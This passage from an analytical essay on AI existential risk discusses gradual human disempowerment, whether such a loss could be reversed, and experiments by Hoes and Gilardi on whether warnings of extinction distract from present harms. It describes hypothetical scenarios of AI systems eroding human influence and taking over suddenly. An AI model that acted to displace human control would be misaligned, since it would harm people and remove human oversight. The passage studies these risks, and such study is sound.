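Resistance would weaken the links in the loop. In the example where each link had a strength of 1.1, halving one link would limit people's total loss to about 30 points instead of nearly everything. Partial correction can therefore be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

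The historical examples are only partly reassuring, however. The Luddites noticed the danger quickly but still lost. The screenwriters could strike because the studios needed them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of influence to disappear. Resistance would probably work best while institutions still depended on people, but the danger would also seem least urgent then.

Governments could easily miss that moment. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario in which politicians rush to rescue industries that visibly collapse, while the slow decline of human participation gets no attention. Elections still take place in this scenario, but the winners mostly approve what AI systems recommend. The calls for a slowdown in September 2026 show that people can also recognise a danger, agree about it in public and do very little.

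Jedlička accepts that governments may suppress a revolt and emerge stronger, and that humanity's escape from past dangers does not guarantee that it will escape this one. His criticism suggests that humans are less likely to lose influence smoothly and without resistance, but they could still lose it after resisting.

### Whether the loss would be permanent

Even a very long loss of influence is not an existential catastrophe if people can eventually reverse it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. This is a demanding test, since for most of history most people had almost no say in how they were governed, yet many of their descendants gained one.

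Those descendants succeeded partly because their rulers needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI could do all of that work, people would lose both their influence and their best means of regaining it. Other means might remain, such as competition for public support among the owners of rival AI systems, or a constitution that keeps certain decisions in human hands. Nobody knows whether such arrangements would last for centuries, but it is equally hard to show that people could never regain their influence.

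Kasirzadeh considers a similar objection to her own scenario, that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity survived. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a failure in one region can spread everywhere, as Covid-19 did. This explains how a collapse could become global, but not why it would be permanent. Most of the economies that the pandemic disrupted recovered within a few years. Recovery from a global collapse would be harder, because no undamaged countries would be left to help the others rebuild. Still, Parfit thought that humanity could rebuild after a war that killed 99 per cent of people. If he was right, a collapse that killed far fewer would be permanent only if something else prevented recovery.

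### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

The accumulative hypothesis also bears on an older dispute about whether warnings of extinction distract from the harm AI is already doing. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar*, which disagrees with the editorial, also quotes a *Washington Post* article in which critics said that claims about extinction "sound closer to a religion than research". Some critics add that speculation about the future benefits AI companies by diverting attention from what their products do now.

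According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords also worried that fears for human existence would distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material and disinformation. It considered those fears exaggerated but did not rule out a catastrophe. The article argues that rich countries can focus so much on preventing future suffering that they ignore people already suffering, especially in poorer countries.

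Critics could mean that the public cares less about present harms after hearing about extinction, or that governments and funders do less about them. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the claim about the public in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. One group read five headlines about existential risk, another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were or how much they would matter.

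The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how they affected ratings of present harms.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect on ratings of present harms |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | AI seemed more capable of causing them, by 0.18 on a five-point scale |
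| May 2024 | 1,500 in the US and 1,500 in the UK | Impact fell by 0.42 and likelihood rose by 0.36 on ten-point scales, but neither change was statistically significant after correction |
| June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | No statistically significant change after correction |

The correction was necessary because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and a few would probably have looked true by chance. The fall of 0.42 narrowly missed the usual standard of significance. It is the only result that supports the critics, and the larger experiment in June did not reproduce it. Participants in the June experiment also thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

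This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about present harms. It is weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage, and no evidence about funding or law. A participant can rate both dangers highly, but a foundation cannot spend the same million dollars twice, and a parliament has limited time to debate new laws. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar reservation about funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. Hoes was also careful, saying in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

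To test the claim about institutions, researchers would have to compare budgets, staff and laws before and after concern about extinction grew, and estimate what would have happened without that concern. One small piece of evidence comes from California, where the governor signed SB 53, on catastrophic risks, and SB 243, on companion chatbots, within a few weeks in 2025. A legislature can evidently deal with both, although it might have passed a stronger chatbot law if it had not also been working on SB 53.

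Warnings about extinction may not attract much attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that campaigns about existential risk have not mobilised the public for long, and that concern about AI rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. People who fear extinction might therefore win more support by campaigning against present harms, though this would serve their aim only if the laws they asked for also reduced the risk of extinction.

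Kasirzadeh hopes that the accumulative hypothesis can bring the two sides together, since both would want to protect elections, power grids and public trust. But she also thinks the two kinds of existential risk call for different safeguards. Central control of the most advanced AI is suited to preventing a sudden takeover, while gradual erosion calls for many separate bodies that each monitor their own sector and share their findings. The two sides would also still compete for money to fund measures that mainly serve one of them, such as rules against biased hiring software or more secure data centres to contain a superintelligent system.
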